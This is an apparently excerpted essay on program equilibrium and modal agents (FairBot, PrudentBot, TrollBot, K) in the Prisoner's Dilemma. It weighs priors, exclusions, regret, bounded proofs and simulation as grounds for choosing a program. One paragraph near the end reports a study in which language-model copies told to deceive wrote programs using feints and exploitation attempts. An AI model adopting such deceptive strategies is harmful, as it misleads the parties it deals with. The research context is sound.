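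The weights depend on which language is chosen for the descriptions. If a language gives J+ a 2-bit name, CooperateBot a 5-bit name and J− a 10-bit name, their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1024, and FairBot leads. Switching languages changes each weight by at most some fixed factor, which matters little to a learner who keeps collecting evidence, but a one-shot game provides no further evidence to correct a bad choice. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior for AIXI exploits the same freedom to choose the language.

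Simplicity is also a doubtful measure of how likely an opponent is. TrollBot's formula is shorter than PrudentBot's, so a simplicity weighting will usually give TrollBot the higher probability. But programmers who want to win will submit PrudentBot far more often.

Even a player with settled weights may find that no agent has the highest average. Suppose the opponent is DefectBot with probability 1/2, and otherwise one of the WaitFairBots, with WFBₖ having probability 1/2ᵏ⁺² for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. None of these opponents can be exploited, so no average can exceed 1.5 (half of 1 plus half of 2). A FairBot that searches in PA+n cooperates with WFBₖ only when k is less than n, so it averages

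1.5 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹,

which is 1.25 for n = 1 and 1.375 for n = 2. No modal agent reaches 1.5. If it defects against DefectBot, it fails to cooperate with some WaitFairBot, and if it cooperates with DefectBot, it averages at most 1. Whatever modal agent the player picks, a FairBot with a large enough n does better. The player can get as close to 1.5 as they like but has to decide when to stop.

### Ruling opponents out

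A player can exclude some opponents instead of weighting them, and look for an agent that does best against the rest. It is hard to find a restriction that excludes the judges but keeps the sensible agents, and then to check that a best agent exists.

Admitting only opponents of rank 0, whose moves don't depend on how the other program plays against third parties, still leaves no best modal agent. This restriction removes TrollBot, J+ and J−, but also PrudentBot. FairBot and UnfairBot both have rank 0, and no modal agent can get both of them to cooperate.

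PrudentBot doesn't even dominate FairBot against these opponents. One agent of rank 0 cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. FairBot gets 2 against this agent, while PrudentBot gets 1.

If the player's own agent must have rank 0 too, it can keep most of PrudentBot's virtues but not all of them. *Yet more modal combat* proposes an agent that refers only to the match it is in, using a weak proof system and a strong one. According to the post, it cooperates with itself and with some FairBots, defects against CooperateBot, and is never exploited. Here is one agent with these properties, with PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one:

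L(V) ↔ □(¬□⊥ → V(L)) ∧ ¬□V(L).

L cooperates if PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates and PA *doesn't*. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so L defects against it. Against a copy of itself, L cooperates:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(L) | false | true | true | true | **C** |

At level 0 every boxed statement holds, so the requirement that PA find no proof fails. Because it fails there, it is met at every later level. PA+1 ignores level 0, so its search succeeds from then on. But L and the ordinary FairBot defect against each other. Any rank-0 agent that defects against CooperateBot has this problem, because mutual cooperation with FairBot would have to be provable, and a rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

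Another option is to admit only unexploitable opponents. TrollBot, J+ and J− drop out because they ignore how their opponent treats them. FairBot and PrudentBot stay, but so does K, the judge that cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with both K and CooperateBot. K has a mirror image:

K−(V) ↔ □V(K−) ∧ □(¬□□⊥ → ¬V(CB)).

K− cooperates with PrudentBot, which gets 2, and defects against FairBot, which gets 1. K does the reverse. No program can get 2 against both, because K requires it to cooperate with CooperateBot and K− requires it to defect. If K and K− are equally likely, FairBot and PrudentBot each average 1.5 against them, so the two opponents cancel exactly, unlike J+ and J−. The restriction also excludes CooperateBot, and exploiting CooperateBot was the reason for preferring PrudentBot to FairBot.

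A rule that opponents must respond only to the agent's actual move against them would exclude every judge. But it would also exclude FairBot, as it does in one-player problems.

The remaining option is to exclude opponents by origin, which is what Barasz and colleagues had in mind when they set TrollBot aside as something nobody would meet naturally. This in effect gives some opponents a weight of zero without ranking the others. It keeps all the agents a player would want to keep, but it relies on a guess about which agents people write, and K is a judge that someone might plausibly write.

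### Asking for guarantees

A player who doesn't trust weights or exclusions might consider only the worst case. An unexploitable agent never scores below 1, and no agent can guarantee more, because no agent scores more than 1 against DefectBot. Every unexploitable agent, including DefectBot, therefore meets this standard.

Decision theorists often use *regret* instead, which is the gap between an agent's score and the best score any agent could get against the same opponent. Minimising the largest regret doesn't separate PrudentBot from DefectBot either. TrollBot gets 3 from J+ and PrudentBot gets 3 from J−, but every agent gets at most 1 from at least one of J+ and J−, so every agent has a regret of at least 2 against some opponent. An unexploitable agent always scores at least 1, and no agent can score more than 3, so the largest regret of both PrudentBot and DefectBot is exactly 2.

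To choose between them, the player has to name some matches where the agent should do well. When Barasz and colleagues announced their paper, LaVictoire gave a list of properties they wanted. The agent should be unexploitable, cooperate with itself and with FairBot, and defect against CooperateBot and many similarly exploitable agents. The paper proves that PrudentBot has the four properties in this table:

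| | Unexploitable | Cooperates with itself | Cooperates with FairBot | Defects against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **DefectBot** | yes | no | no | yes |
| **CliqueBot** | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **FairBot** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **K** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **L** | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **PrudentBot** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

It wasn't obvious that any agent could have all four. An earlier candidate, Masquerade, came close but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until two of its members wrote the program that works out the results of matches between modal agents.

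LaVictoire's reason for the last column is that the world isn't divided into agents and non-agents. Any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict you can be, in effect, a CooperateBot or DefectBot, and he didn't want an agent that makes concessions to rocks for not falling on it. If a player's opponents are things like rocks and programs like FairBot, PrudentBot gets the most that any player could get from each of them. Barasz and colleagues call it "good enough" in this sense among the modal agents one might expect to encounter. LaVictoire recommended a finite version on the same basis, for a player whose program will have plenty of computing power.

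More than one agent has all four properties on the list. PrudentBot could test its opponent's move against DefectBot in PA+2, PA+3 or any stronger theory and still have them all. These versions score differently against some other opponents, including J−. The list also includes exploiting CooperateBot, but a player who expected to meet K would leave that item out.

Limiting proof length creates a difficulty for PrudentBot. FairBot needs only a short proof that its opponent cooperates, but PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that a search fails. Without a length limit, it does this by moving up to the stronger system PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that with a limit there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit. They trace the unsettled matches in their library to the open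 question of whether a proof system can show, in about *n* symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length *n*. A programmer can avoid the question by giving the DefectBot test enough room to check every short proof in turn, but the number of proofs grows exponentially with their length.

### Best replies to the programs that are there

Program equilibrium requires much less than dominance, because each program only has to be a best reply to the program the other player submits. No agent can get more than 2 from an unexploitable opponent, so any two unexploitable agents that cooperate with each other are in equilibrium. This includes any pairing of FairBot and PrudentBot, or of either with itself. In *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, Alex Mennen notes that FairBot against PrudentBot is also a *strong* equilibrium, meaning that the players couldn't both gain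 by changing their programs together.

But this requirement is too weak to determine which agent to choose. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, and Tennenholtz's result implies that some pairs of programs that divide the gains unequally are too. For example, each program could defect unless the other has the expected text, in which case player 1's program always cooperates and player 2's cooperates 60% of the time. Player 1 averages 1.2 and player 2 averages 2.4. Player 1 has no reason to switch programs, since player 2's program would then defect and player 1 would get at most 1.

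Equilibrium also gives no reason to prefer PrudentBot to FairBot. The two differ in how they play against CooperateBot, but CooperateBot never appears in an equilibrium if each player submits a single program. The opponent's best reply to CooperateBot is to defect, and the player who submitted CooperateBot would then gain by switching to DefectBot.

If several cooperative equilibria exist, players who prepare for different ones may end up defecting. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asked whether this happens with the programs that researchers had proposed. There were four, besides CliqueBot:

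- FairBot, under the name DUPOC ("defect unless proof of opponent cooperation").
- CIMCIC, which cooperates if PA proves that *if* it cooperates, then its opponent does too.
- A PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ.
- ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

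The last one avoids the infinite regress of programs that simulate each other, because at each step there is a chance ε that the chain ends in cooperation. It also has to keep ε small. An opponent that defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε, so cooperation is a best reply only if ε is at most 1/2. (With Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 2/3.)

Oesterheld showed that all four cooperate with each other and that every pair forms an equilibrium, provided θ is at most 1 − ε. Löb's theorem does the work again. For FairBot against ε-grounded FairBot, the argument goes like this:

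1. If FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot does too, either at random or by copying. PA can prove this.
2. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
3. So PA proves that if "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates in return.

The condition on θ matters because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. A PrudentBot that cooperates only with programs certain to defect against DefectBot will therefore defect against ε-grounded FairBot, averaging 1 + 2ε instead of the 2 it could have had.

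Oesterheld finds the results reassuring, and for these programs they are. But they cover slightly less variety than the number of programs suggests, because without limits on proof length CIMCIC behaves exactly like FairBot, for much the same reason that James Payor's agent does. Not all robust programs are compatible, since K and PrudentBot defect against each other. FairBot cooperates with K, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot, so a player who cares mainly about compatibility with programs like these has a reason to choose FairBot over PrudentBot.

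### Programs with limited resources

Two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs do when they meet, and that all of them got it wrong at first. The tempting answer is that both defect, because each waits for the other until the limit runs out.

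A program is *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever a proof that its opponent cooperates exists within its limit, where the limit includes an allowance G that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Critch proves that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once their limits are large enough, even if their code differs. CooperateBot is G-fair because the definition never requires a program to defect. PrudentBot isn't, because it defects against CooperateBot despite having a proof that CooperateBot cooperates. The theorem therefore supports bounded FairBots directly, but a bounded PrudentBot needs a separate argument.

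Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may also be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of an opponent such as a large neural network. Running the opponent is easier, so they study programs that simulate their opponents. Like modal agents, these programs have the advantage of responding in the same way to programs that behave the same.

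With three or more players, if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε more on average, and for small ε the process can go on forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, and simulates all the players at earlier rounds only, so every chain of simulations ends at the first round.

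With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without it, no simulation-based programs can sustain everything that Tennenholtz's programs can. The positive result only partly helps someone choosing a program, because simulation is less brittle than text comparison but makes nearly all of the old equilibria available again.

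### Other games

Mutual cooperation is an obvious target in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. It is less obvious in Mennen's version, which changes only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, from 3 to 10. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium there, earning 2 each, but the players would average 3.25 each if both tossed a coin to choose between CooperateBot and DefectBot. They would average 5 each if exactly one exploited the other in every match, with equal chances of being the exploiter.

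Modal agents can arrange this without communicating. Mennen constructs two agents for each player so that whichever two meet, one exploits the other, and each player wins half the time. This isn't an equilibrium, because a player could submit DefectBot instead and exploit both of the other player's agents. To prevent this, Mennen uses an infinite series of agents, each of which also checks how its opponent treats earlier agents in the series. This produces an equilibrium in which each player averages 5. Mennen also proves that the series has to be infinite, because a player whose agents have an upper limit on their rank can't average more than 2 in any equilibrium.

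In some games, whatever the outcome, some of the players can gain by changing it. In one of Mennen's examples, three pirates must divide ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if two of them propose it. Whatever they plan, some pair can gain by splitting the third's share. Barasz and colleagues had already listed games with several reasonable outcomes as an open problem. The natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but provide no way to solve it.

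### Selecting among equilibria

One response is to let a population choose. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a library of eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found three groups:

| | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully cooperative** | 100% | 2 |
| **CooperateBot, OBot and EBot mixed** | 61% | 1.5 |
| **Fully uncooperative** | 0% | 0 |

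(EBot is a simulating program that cooperates only with opponents that defect against DefectBot and also cooperate with CooperateBot or with EBot itself.)

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot, the FairBot with a proof limit, with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. If DupocBot's share were smaller, DefectBot or OBot, neither of which can exploit DupocBot, would earn more than 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation. DefectBot would earn more than 2 if CooperateBot's share were above 2/3. OBot earns 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot, so when CooperateBot's share is 2/3, TitForTatBot's can be at most 2/9. That leaves 1/9 for DupocBot.

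Duclaux and colleagues then started simulated populations from random mixtures and let programs that earned more than average spread. Every population ended up fully cooperative, usually with a mix of DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, the two programs that punish an exact text, reduced the figure from 100% to 97.5%. This is good evidence that FairBot is useful in that setting, though PrudentBot wasn't among the competitors, and a few match results depend on an assumption about the open question on proof lengths. The results also depend on the choice of opponents in the library, which includes TitForTatBot, a simulating J+, but no K.

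Equilibria of this kind also depend on how much the players can see of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap a program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

Language models can now write the programs, so we can see what they submit. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read strategies. They gave each model the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. This is essentially what J+ has to determine. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the class names hidden and 84% with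 every name scrambled. A J+ that relied on it would have misjudged about one opponent in eight. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are far more capable.

They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs against each other over ten rounds of revision, with each side able to read the other's previous program. Copies told to avoid deception mostly wrote defensive measures and did most of the direct imitation. Copies told to deceive where it helped made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. So even when one model writes all the programs, the mix of opponents depends on what the model's users ask for, which simplicity weights don't take into account.

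A designer with power over all the players can instead change the game. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* proposes a wrapper that every agent must go through and that binds agents to the moves they declare, so they can cooperate without reading each other's code. The wrapper avoids the choice among programs, but a player who can only submit one program can't impose it.

### Is there a useful kind of optimality to find?

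Arbital's page on modal combat calls it an open question how to formalise a good notion of optimality for modal agents. A later commenter on the page thinks that the evidence points away from any "deeply useful form of optimality" here, and that provability logic has turned out to be more restrictive than *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The commenter describes modal combat as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts, but no longer essential to research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the workshop where the 2014 paper began. A comment under Mennen's post also calls modal combat "increasingly deprecated".

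In their 2014 paper, Barasz and colleagues wrote that they had "not actually ruled out" a criterion that matches intuitions about correct decisions, and that small departures from the modal framework might remove some of the obstacles. LaVictoire hoped that some other class of agents would behave better, just as games without an equilibrium in definite moves always have one in random moves. Mennen later confirmed part of that hope by showing that every finite game between modal agents has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise their moves. It is still unknown whether there is always an equilibrium that the players couldn't jointly improve on.

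The pessimistic comment is a researcher's unproven judgment. The complaint about provability logic applies to some of the obstacles more than others. An agent that could assign probabilities might do better against a WaitFairBot, since it wouldn't have to wait for certainty. It would do no better against both DefectBot and TrollBot, which would still require opposite moves in the match against DefectBot.

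It is easy to find a criterion that some agents meet and others don't. One is getting the highest possible score against each of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, which PrudentBot does and FairBot doesn't. The open problem is hard because the criterion must also be natural, and nobody has found a reason to use that list of opponents, or any other, that doesn't depend on an estimate of who will be playing.
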